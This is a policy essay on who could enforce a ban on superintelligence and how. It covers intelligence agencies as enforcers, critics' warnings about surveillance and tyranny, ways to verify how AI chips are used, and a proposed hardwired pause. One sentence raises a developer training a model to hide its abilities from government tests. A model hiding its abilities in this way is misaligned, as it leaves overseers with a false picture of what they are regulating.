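The institute had ties to the intelligence services before it changed its name. It grew out of a government taskforce set up in 2023, whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ. It still belongs to the science ministry, not the intelligence services, and it still publishes much of its research and studies whether AI could escape human control. It tests models with the developers' cooperation and has no legal power to stop a company from building one.

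Britain's arrangement gives civilian testers access to secret expertise without handing the decisions to an intelligence agency. The arrangement has not been tested by a serious dispute, because the institute has no power to give orders.

### Secret evidence and the courts

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the American test for covered frontier models is classified, whereas the EU publishes its criteria for sorting AI by risk. Under Executive Order 14409, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". This secrecy does little harm while the scheme is voluntary, but if building a covered model could send someone to prison, developers would need to know which models were covered.

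Secrecy can help an enforcer. A developer who knew every question in a test could train a model to hide its abilities, and a government that explained how it had found one secret data centre might never find the next. These are reasons to hide particular test questions and intelligence sources, but not to keep a legal threshold secret.

Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold a report on a plane crash that had killed several civilian engineers, because the government claimed the report contained military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

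Judges can handle classified evidence, defenders of a security role can reply. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up its wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. Courts can therefore require some openness even in a national-security case. But the ruling did not entitle Ralls to see the classified evidence, and an AI company in the same position could not ask outside scientists to check the government's reasoning.

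### An enforcer that wants the technology

The agencies that would search for forbidden AI also want to use the most capable AI. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the FBI and Clayton's office are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that their staff can use new models sooner. The defence secretary and the NSA's director are also to help companies protect those models from theft. An official who had to shut down a supplier's most advanced project would be taking away a tool that colleagues were waiting for.

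Emil Michael's two jobs create this conflict within the Super Intelligence Force. He is developing the system that AI companies will use to warn the government about breaches and other problems. The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office also reports to him. Its head describes the mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A company that reported a dangerous new capability would therefore be telling an official whose staff might want to use it.

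The NSA has faced a similar choice when it finds flaws in software. It can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep a flaw secret and use it for spying. The agency reportedly exploited one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after hackers had stolen the tool that used the flaw. The hackers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. The NSA would face the same temptation with a dangerous AI model, which it could learn from or use before anyone else.

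Armed forces sometimes give up a weapon when their government bans it. The US Army helped destroy the American stockpile of chemical weapons, and international inspectors checked the work, which ended in 2023. Soldiers had little use for those weapons by then. They would have far more reason to resist losing an AI system they relied on every day, so outside inspectors would matter even more.

### What inspectors could learn about users

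Data centres that run AI models hold people's private conversations with chatbots and many companies' confidential documents. An inspector checking whether someone is training a forbidden model should rarely need any of this, but an intelligence officer with the same access might find it valuable for unrelated reasons.

Government Executive reports that the June memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. Lawful surveillance is still allowed, and American law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans. Foreign customers might move their data elsewhere if the NSA started inspecting American data centres. In 2015, after Snowden's disclosures, the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that had let thousands of companies transfer personal data to the United States.

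Security officials could fairly reply that existing law already lets them demand much of this data from companies, and that they train their staff to handle secrets. But a company has a chance to object when an agency demands particular records, and it may not get that chance if an inspector has continuous access. Congress could limit inspectors to records of how the chips are used, but violations of that limit would be hard to detect if the inspectorate were secret.

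### Supplying tips and making decisions

Most of the case for security agencies supports using them to find violations, but not to set the rules or decide who has broken them. At Fordow, intelligence services supplied the tip, and IAEA inspectors visited the plant within weeks and reported to the agency's members. The MIRI agreement would divide the work similarly.

In September 2007, Israel acted alone and bombed a building in Syria that it suspected was a secret reactor, without first telling the IAEA. The United States did not give the agency its evidence until April 2008, after Syria had cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The attack stopped the project, which inspectors might not have managed to do, but nobody independent had the chance to check the target beforehand.

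Such checks matter because tips can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors visited sites that intelligence services had recommended. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, later said they had found anything at only three of those sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. If the agencies that supplied the tips had also judged whether they were right, a mistaken tip could have become an official finding.

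American law already keeps some intelligence agencies out of domestic enforcement. The 1947 act that created the CIA denies it police and subpoena powers. But the FBI both gathers intelligence and investigates federal crimes. If Congress banned superintelligence, FBI agents would probably investigate suspected offenders, whichever body acted as regulator. A civilian department could still set the thresholds, and a court would decide guilt.

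Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA already does more than supply information, because its director decides which models to designate. The agency could instead run its tests and pass the results to a civilian office, which would make the decision and publish as much of the reasoning as it safely could.

The civilian office would need its own experts, or it might approve whatever the NSA recommended. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian body that now houses the government's AI testing centre, endorsed an NSA-developed method of generating random numbers for encryption. Cryptographers warned the following year that the method could contain a back door. The institute withdrew it in 2014, after press reports based on Snowden's files indicated that the NSA had put one there.

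## The case that no enforcer could be trusted

Any enforcer of a ban would hold powers it could abuse, and some critics conclude that nobody should have them. Some fear its surveillance, or what it might do with AI that nobody else may build. Others doubt that officials know enough to set the limits, or object to foreigners having authority over their country. Not all of these critics oppose a ban. Someone who distrusts a world agency might accept a national regulator, while someone who expects surveillance to end in tyranny would probably reject both.

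### Surveillance and lasting tyranny

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how far surveillance might have to go to stop a sufficiently dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million might use such a bomb whatever the punishment, so the police would have to stop every attempt in advance.

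He imagines they might do this by having everyone wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. The system would cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output in total.

Bostrom warns that even a surveillance system kept in reserve would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operated, and by showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He does not say whether the protection would be worth the risk, so it is a mistake to cite him as an advocate of mass surveillance.

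An AI ban would need this kind of surveillance only if almost anyone could build the forbidden system. At present, building one takes thousands of scarce chips, so AI is more like a real nuclear weapon than Bostrom's imaginary bomb. Bostrom agrees that restricting materials works well against some threats. Supporters of a ban can therefore reply that inspectors would monitor chips instead of people.

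That reply may not remain valid for decades. If training keeps getting more efficient at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁰ in a little over eight years. On the assumptions used earlier, a single H100 could do that training in less than three days. The trend might slow, especially if a ban stopped large experiments. If it continued, the enforcer would have to monitor fairly ordinary computers or prevent the research that makes training more efficient.

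Preventing research means watching what people write and say. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, supported the mathematician Daniel Bernstein when he challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption software. In 1996 a federal judge ruled in his case that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. American researchers could make a similar argument against a ban on publishing training algorithms, though a court might accept a narrow restriction if the danger were grave enough.

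Secrecy would make such a restriction harder to trust. Bostrom recalls that in the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the US Energy Department had gone to court to stop it. The article's author, Howard Morland, objected to letting a few official experts decide which topics were off limits. An AI enforcer would have the same power over computer science, and outsiders could not easily check whether a forbidden algorithm was dangerous.

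Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, worries more about how long a tyranny could last. He wrote a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China allowed more normal lives after Mao. He argues that a totalitarian regime can survive only if its leaders' successors still believe in it. As long as free countries exist, the regime has to expose those successors to foreign ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so a tyranny that captured it might never end.

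Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. In Econlib (2008), he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for world government. But he also wrote that AI was not clearly a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will weigh the dangers of AI and world government differently.

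Caplan's argument also applies only if the enforcer is close to being a world government. A treaty between the United States and China would leave almost 200 countries with their own laws, schools and newspapers, so a dictatorship would still face outside influences. Caplan says the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. A superintelligence that obeyed a dictator might do that, because it could run the state without growing old or changing its loyalties. A supporter of a ban could therefore use his argument against an unrestricted race.

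### Who would still have powerful AI

Another fear is that a ban would take advanced AI away from everyone except the people policing it. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose doubts that governments would agree on a global pause (Belrose, 2023). If they did, she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would make "permanent global tyranny" unacceptably likely. She refers readers to other writers for the details.

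Belrose thinks a pause that covers only some countries is more realistic, and she expects it to shift power towards those who ignore the rules. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, and the least cautious researchers would work for companies in countries without a pause. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), an overview of the same debate, includes the related argument that weak enforcement would mainly hurt the companies that care most about safety, because they are the most likely to obey.

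Belrose also worries about what happens when a pause ends. She expects the computing power a given sum can buy to double every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times greater after a decade. Developers could then use all of that extra power at once, and a few AI systems might suddenly become much more powerful than the rest. The MIRI agreement would put new chips under supervision, but companies could keep buying them for permitted work. Whoever decided when to lift the ban would also influence which developers were best placed to build those systems.

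The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to central control for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under human control. They worry less about superintelligence than about people using AI to commit terrorism, undermine democracy or exploit others. They argue that uniting against superintelligence would concentrate power over AI. They would rather protect people from misuse by spreading that power, which often means making capable AI more widely available.

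The fear of concentrated power rests mainly on the assumption that the enforcer could have AI it denied to others. Under a ban without exceptions, nobody would have superintelligence, but several of the plans leave room for exceptions. Miotti's proposed agency would study powerful AI itself, and the MIRI agreement gives foreign inspectors less access to military data centres. The Sanders and Casar bill might not bind the armed forces unless Congress said so.

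Supporters of a ban can answer that lawmakers should forbid such exemptions, above all for the enforcing state. This would remove much of the problem in principle, although outsiders would still have to check the enforcer's own laboratories. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, observes that most governments have seemed more concerned with keeping their lead in AI than with its dangers. A government with that priority would probably still try to keep a military exemption.

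Supporters of a ban point out that a race without rules would concentrate power too, since it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that competition will spread the technology widely, since few organisations can afford to train a leading model even now. It will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not expect one developer to leap to superintelligence. They disagree with supporters of a ban more about whether superintelligence is coming than about the danger of concentrated power.

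### Whether anyone knows where to draw the line

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather all the knowledge scattered among millions of people. An AI enforcer would have a similar difficulty, since it would have to predict which unbuilt systems would be dangerous and which useful. The experts it consulted would disagree. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, notes that reasonable experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, what risks it will pose and which rules would suit it.

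An enforcer could easily set the limit too high. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, yet its training took less than half the computation that would trigger the congressional pause. Belrose predicted in 2023 that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model. For example, they could build a model that has fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) but uses them more efficiently.

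The damage from a limit that is too low is harder to see, because nobody finds out what the forbidden research would have discovered. Belrose is particularly worried about the damage to AI safety research. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, a common method, has made chatbots both less harmful and much more useful, so an official who wanted to permit safety research but forbid progress in capabilities would struggle to classify it. Belrose expects the need for official approval to slow safety research substantially, just as she thinks drug regulators slow medical research.

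Ban supporters can reply that a simple prohibition requires less knowledge than case-by-case regulation. Police can enforce a speed limit without knowing which driver would crash. Hayek preferred general rules, announced in advance, to decisions left to officials. His objection therefore applies more strongly to a regulator that licenses each model, or to MIRI's list of approved training techniques, than to a flat limit on computation. The enforcer could still make mistakes each time it revised the limit.

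Supporters also think an unnecessary ban would be a smaller mistake than failing to impose a necessary one, because the first would delay new medicines and other benefits while the second could lead to human extinction. *Radical Optionality* makes the more modest point that delay has its own risks. The comparison favours a ban only if the chance of catastrophe is substantial and governments could lift the ban if they learned it was unnecessary. But Belrose expects the question of when to end a pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research.

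Bostrom sees a similar danger in global governance. If one ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better policy. Countries with different rules could learn from each other, but an AI ban would leave fewer differences to learn from. Lawmakers could make a ban expire after a few years unless they renewed it. This would force them to re-examine the evidence, though companies could spend those years preparing to resume development.

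### National self-government

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that he also compared warnings about AI to earlier warnings about climate change. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that in the same speech he rejected global taxes and global government and argued that nations have a right to remain sovereign. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, who were going to the UN to ask for oversight.

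Trump combined two objections: that the dangers of AI are exaggerated, and that an international ban would mean foreign control. The first applies equally to a national ban. The second does not, because Congress could ban superintelligence without giving foreigners any authority. Trump's Justice Department already coordinates prosecutions for the misuse of AI, so he evidently accepts some national enforcement.

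Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports globalisation, makes a more developed argument in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. He argues that people harmed by a national government can "vote with their feet" by moving abroad, but nobody could leave a world government. He also argues that voters, who already know too little about national policy, would have even more trouble supervising a world government, and that it could become authoritarian.

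Somin fears an enforcer that people cannot escape, but supporters of an AI ban want AI developers to have no escape, because a company could defeat the ban by moving. No design can completely remove this conflict. A treaty limited to advanced AI could make it much smaller, since dissidents could still leave a repressive country even if AI laboratories had nowhere to go. Somin's objection would become stronger if the enforcer used its powers for other purposes.

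Supporters can also point out that countries use their sovereignty when they sign treaties. The United States already admits international chemical weapons inspectors, and it would keep the right to withdraw from an AI agreement. But this argument does not apply to countries that never joined. Under the MIRI agreement, the coalition could cut them off from new chips, and members could bomb a dangerous project on their territory. Their citizens would have had no vote on the rules or on the people enforcing them.

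Bostrom applies this reasoning to a case far more extreme than an AI ban. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, every country would have to monitor its citizens or find another reliable way to stop anyone from doing so. A country that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates. An AI ban might never require such monitoring, but a government that refused to let inspectors into its data centres could expect similar treatment, even if its reasons were respectable.

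The sovereignty objection is therefore more serious for smaller countries than for the United States, which could veto decisions under a two-power agreement. Many leaders of smaller countries, including those of Finland, Kenya and Singapore, have nevertheless asked for international oversight. An agency like ISIA would at least let their governments vote in the conference of members and compete for seats on the council. For them, concern about sovereignty is a reason to prefer an international agency to joint control by Washington and Beijing, although Trump uses the same concern to reject both.

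### What the critics would accept

Belrose would oppose a pause even if she trusted the enforcer, because she expects one to make AI less safe. Somin's argument is about world government, so it doesn't rule out national bans or, perhaps, narrow treaties. Bostrom leaves the question open and suggests starting with partial measures. For biotechnology, these include checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff and tracking important equipment, which is fairly close to what supporters of an AI ban propose for chips.

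Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three complaints: extraordinary interventions restrict activity because of "anticipated harms", limit the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and "bypass normal processes of governance".

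The first two complaints would apply to an act of Congress banning superintelligence, but the third would not, because elected legislators would pass the act and courts could review it. The MIRI agreement is more vulnerable to the third complaint, since its Director-General could act alone to change a training limit for thirty days. Acting on anticipated harm is less unusual than the essay suggests. Governments require nuclear reactors to be licensed before any accident occurs, and the licence restricts careful operators as well as careless ones.

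Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source. For example, software companies could fix security flaws faster, and laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA. These measures need no worldwide enforcer and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for such measures. Supporters of a ban would also object that society can recover from a cyberattack but perhaps not from losing control of a superintelligence.

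Concern for civil liberties sometimes leads people to defend AI rules. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Government use of AI also threatens privacy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discusses in an interview with Persuasion how new models make domestic surveillance easier. A ban that applied to the government as well as companies would keep more powerful tools from its security agencies, but it would do little about existing models, which can transcribe and search enormous numbers of recorded calls.

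## How much surveillance a ban would need

The surveillance a ban requires depends mainly on how much computing power the forbidden work takes. An enforcer can concentrate on a few factories and very large data centres if the work takes 100,000 AI chips, but has to look inside ordinary offices and universities if it takes 16.

Two surveys cover most of the methods an enforcer could use: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written by a team mostly from RAND. Both assume that the cheat is a government with plenty of money and good engineers, which is harder to catch than a company.

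Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check that declared computing does what its owner claims and make sure that nobody is hiding more. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so a government that defeated one could still be caught by another.

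### Chips, electricity and buildings

The least intrusive step is to record who buys AI chips and where the chips are. An enforcer would learn how much computing power each company owns, which is commercially sensitive but reveals nothing about its research or customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to support its export controls. The checks would establish whether chips stay where they should be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry them out.

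Inspectors could start counting chips at once. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could be located remotely instead. Servers around the world would send the chip a signal and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. Each reply would carry a digital signature made with a secret key stored in the chip, so the method depends on keeping that key secret.

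Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at splitting a training run across many sites. Several modest buildings could do work that once needed an enormous one.

Electricity records can help an enforcer find the largest sites. With cooling, 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use. But 16 H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Searching household electricity bills for a cluster that small would produce a huge number of false alarms, so an enforcer would have little reason to request those bills.

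An inspector inside a data centre can also see how the chips are connected, and could limit what they do without reading any code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a user's question only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a slow link to everything else, which is enough for sending text but not for joining a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The restriction would work less well if developers found ways to train models with less communication between chips.

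### What the chips are doing

A ban that lets people keep using existing models is harder to monitor, because most AI chips can be used both to train models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish the two by power use alone if a government were trying to disguise its training.

One solution is to audit computation much as accountants audit money. The owner declares which jobs the chips ran and for how long. Inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. If legitimate jobs account for nearly all the hours the chips could have worked, too few remain for a forbidden training run.

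Explaining "nearly all" of a site's computing can be very demanding. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, slightly fewer than in the earlier examples. If the ban began at 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 100,000 of these chips could complete a banned run with less than 0.1 per cent of its yearly capacity, so auditors would have to explain more than 99.9 per cent of what the chips did. If the ban began at 10²⁶ FLOP, they could leave up to 8 per cent unexplained. A lower threshold therefore requires much closer monitoring, even at sites whose owners have declared everything.

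Engineers hope to automate these checks so that inspectors see only the result. One design, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that FlexHEG's records could prove how much computation a developer used, which data went into a model, and that the chip did not perform certain operations. The records would identify the data by a hash, a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

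The same kind of hardware could also prevent a training run from starting until every party approved it. This would give the enforcer much more power than a meter does, since anyone who controlled the approvals could stop legitimate work. Baker and colleagues advise caution with devices that both monitor and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses them to penalise an owner.

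The methods for verifying how AI chips are used are not ready to rely on. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a technical essay on the AI Alignment Forum, says that verifying inference well enough to slow training substantially would require inspectors to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recheck outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could get out. Its author knew of no prototype that had met any of these standards.

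If governments do not trust the monitoring devices, they will probably ask to see more, and *The Closing Window* (2026) expects that they might demand to see everything the chips run. As a last resort, a state could switch its chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would protect secrets very well but would end the useful services the chips provide. Better monitoring technology is therefore partly a way to protect privacy, because without it states would have to choose between showing inspectors everything and giving up the chips.

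### Code, data and conversations

If a ban allows only approved training methods, as the MIRI agreement does for medium-sized runs, inspectors have to read a developer's code to see which methods it uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also considers logging and reviewing training data, because better data can improve a model even if the algorithm stays the same. An enforcer with access to both the code and the data would know almost everything a competitor would want to steal.

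Confidential computing could reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. It creates a sealed area inside a chip where only software approved by both sides can run, and neither side can see the other's secrets. An inspector could test a model there without being able to copy it. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government.

Reading a company's code mainly threatens the company, but enforcing a ban on research could also affect its customers, because a capable chatbot can help them design a better training algorithm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes software that would scan everything passing through a model, including users' questions and the model's answers, for signs of forbidden research. Running a capable model takes relatively few chips, so the enforcer could be confident in the results only if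 it scanned almost every cluster that could run one.

AI companies already scan many conversations for misuse, but under a ban the results could go to an enforcer with the power to start a criminal investigation. Even very accurate software would make many mistakes, partly because a student asking for help with a machine-learning course could look much like someone breaking the law. If people sent a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would produce 10,000 false reports every day.

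The enforcer could reduce the harm by scanning only the most capable models and having the company review each report before passing it on. But the enforcer would then depend more on the company's honesty, and people could still run models on their own computers.

### Researchers' work and private messages

Under the most intrusive plans, inspectors would monitor researchers directly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, but could not change anything. AI Frontiers expects that they could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

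This is probably right about large companies. It is hard to run a secret project with hundreds of people when an inspector can read their messages, and the companies already have the monitoring systems. Employees also know that their employer can read what they write at work.

Monitoring is more worrying when the reader works for a foreign government, because staff use the same systems to discuss illness, complain about managers and joke about politics. A researcher in California with parents in Shanghai could reasonably worry about a Chinese official reading those messages, and a Chinese researcher who had criticised the Communist Party would have even more to fear. Inspectors could search only for technical terms, or ask a neutral team to remove personal messages first, but either precaution would make it easier to hide a violation in ordinary conversation.

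Research also takes place outside large companies, and a professor or student could discover a more efficient training method with little more than a laptop and published papers. Enforcing a ban on such work could mean reading university email or questioning people about what they had discussed with friends. Americans who design nuclear weapons accept background checks and rules about what they can publish, but they chose jobs that require a security clearance. Many people who work on machine learning use it to study proteins or translate languages, and never expected to need a clearance.

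Fear of an investigation could also discourage legal research, even if no one were prosecuted. If the boundary between legal and banned research were unclear, a cautious university might cancel a useful project on making medical AI cheaper to train, because the same method could make a banned model cheaper.

An enforcer could slow research in less intrusive ways that leave most private communication alone. A new training method usually needs testing on many chips before anyone knows whether it works for large models, and the enforcer could refuse permission for those experiments. It could also stop journals and conferences from publishing certain results, though that would raise the same free-speech problem as the American encryption cases. Each measure would slow the spread of better methods, but neither would stop every discovery.

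Whistleblower programmes are even less intrusive, because the enforcer hears only from people who choose to speak. Interviews put more pressure on staff, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology if it became available. Both methods work best against large projects, because more people might talk, and a small team of loyal friends could keep a project secret for years.

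### What an enforcer could use now

The first methods to be ready mostly rely on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that a determined government could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but they think physical inspections can often make up for missing technology.

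A ban introduced next year would be more intrusive than one introduced after five years of preparation, because inspectors could not yet rely on sealed devices and would have to spend more time in buildings and question more people. Governments could reduce the intrusion by paying for research on the devices now, even if they have not decided whether they want a ban.

A simpler rule could also help at the start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend all their computing power on inference for outside customers. The group considers this relatively simple to enforce. Inspectors could compare the capacity of a company's chips with the computing power its customers used, and investigate a large gap. They would not have to judge whether a particular experiment was dangerous, because the company would not be allowed to run any. The AI Futures Project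 sees the rule only as a stopgap, and following it for long would be very expensive for a company.

Baker and colleagues limit their fairly optimistic conclusions to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They do this partly to protect privacy, since nobody would need to inspect smaller users. But smaller projects become more important as training improves.

### How better algorithms shrink the target

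At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 H100s would complete a run at the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. The 16 that people could keep unregistered under the agreement would take about five years. The table shows how long each cluster would need to achieve the same result three years later, for different rates of improvement in training efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
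|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 days | 7 months |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 26 hours | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 hours | 8 days |

With a threefold gain each year, someone could produce the once-forbidden model in a little over two months on a cluster that inspectors never visit. The run would exceed 10²² FLOP and so still need approval, but the enforcer might never learn of it. With a sixfold gain, the run would fall below 10²² FLOP too and would be legal unless the enforcer had lowered the thresholds.

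The limits are easy to lower on paper, but the enforcer would then have to monitor smaller clusters too. After three years of threefold annual gains, it would have to cut the unregistered allowance from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of one to make the run take five years again. With sixfold annual gains, the allowance would fall to less than a tenth of an H100. A top gaming graphics card exceeds that, so the enforcer would end up registering home computers as well as inspecting data centres.

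These rates are very uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That range is roughly a twofold to fivefold gain in efficiency each year. Some improvements may work only in large training runs, and would be of little use to someone with 16 chips. That person would also need good data and enough expertise to avoid wasting months on failed attempts.

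If the ban and its research restrictions reduced the yearly gain to 1.5-fold, then after three years a cluster of 16 chips would still need almost a year and a half. The enforcer would have much longer to find the cluster and would not need to monitor home computers.

*Is a pause enforceable*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, suggests that every enforcement policy may have a breakdown point, when training runs become too small to police. A chip-only ban can delay that point only by covering smaller clusters or extending to research, so a ban that begins with modest surveillance will probably need more if it lasts many years. A short ban might avoid that increase, especially if governments used the time to find out whether they could control more capable systems.

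Adding chips during a ban would also make cheating harder to catch in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause in which the United States and China stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power. If one of them cheats later in the pause, it can move ahead faster than it could have at the start. For example, if a country's computing power doubled every year for five years, a training run that once took a year would take about eleven days. The other side would have far less time to notice and respond, so inspectors would need to visit more often or monitor the chips continuously.

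### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers have proposed changing the chips so that fewer people need watching. Their October 2026 working paper describes a "hardwired pause", under which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan to Nautilus. The pause would last about ten years, during which people could keep using existing AI models but companies could not train better ones at any useful speed.

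The new chips would restrict the operations that training requires and inference does not. A more extreme design builds one approved model permanently into the circuits, which makes the chip useless for training because the model's numbers cannot change. Such chips already exist. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), one of them, the Taalas HC1, performs ten times as well as a GPU, the type of processor that most AI developers use. Companies have had little reason to buy a chip that becomes obsolete with the next model, but during a pause there would be no next model to replace it.

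Inference-only chips could do a lot to protect privacy. The hardware itself would prevent most forbidden work, so an inspector would not need to see what a chip was doing. The enforcer could concentrate on the few factories that make advanced chips, where it would see chip designs and production figures but no private conversations and very little AI research.

The plan also deals with the danger that computing power will build up during a pause. As inference-only chips became available, governments would retire the older ones. A country that abandoned the agreement would then have few chips suitable for training, and making more would take time, so its rivals would have longer to respond than if it had a large stock of Nvidia's latest chips.

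The paper assumes both the United States and China want a pause, provided each can check that the other is keeping to it. Fithian told Nautilus that imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder. He also said China has less computing hardware than OpenAI alone. If so, China has more to fear from American cheating than the United States has from Chinese cheating, at least at first, and would probably insist on close inspection of American data centres.

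They also assume that governments can find nearly all the existing chips. Fithian points out that companies record expensive equipment when they buy it and claim tax relief on it, so the records should be extensive. This argument is strong for ordinary businesses but much weaker for military laboratories and smugglers, who don't need a tax deduction. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. The lowest estimate of the number of H100s smuggled into China is 100,000, so missing chips could matter even if most owners were honest.

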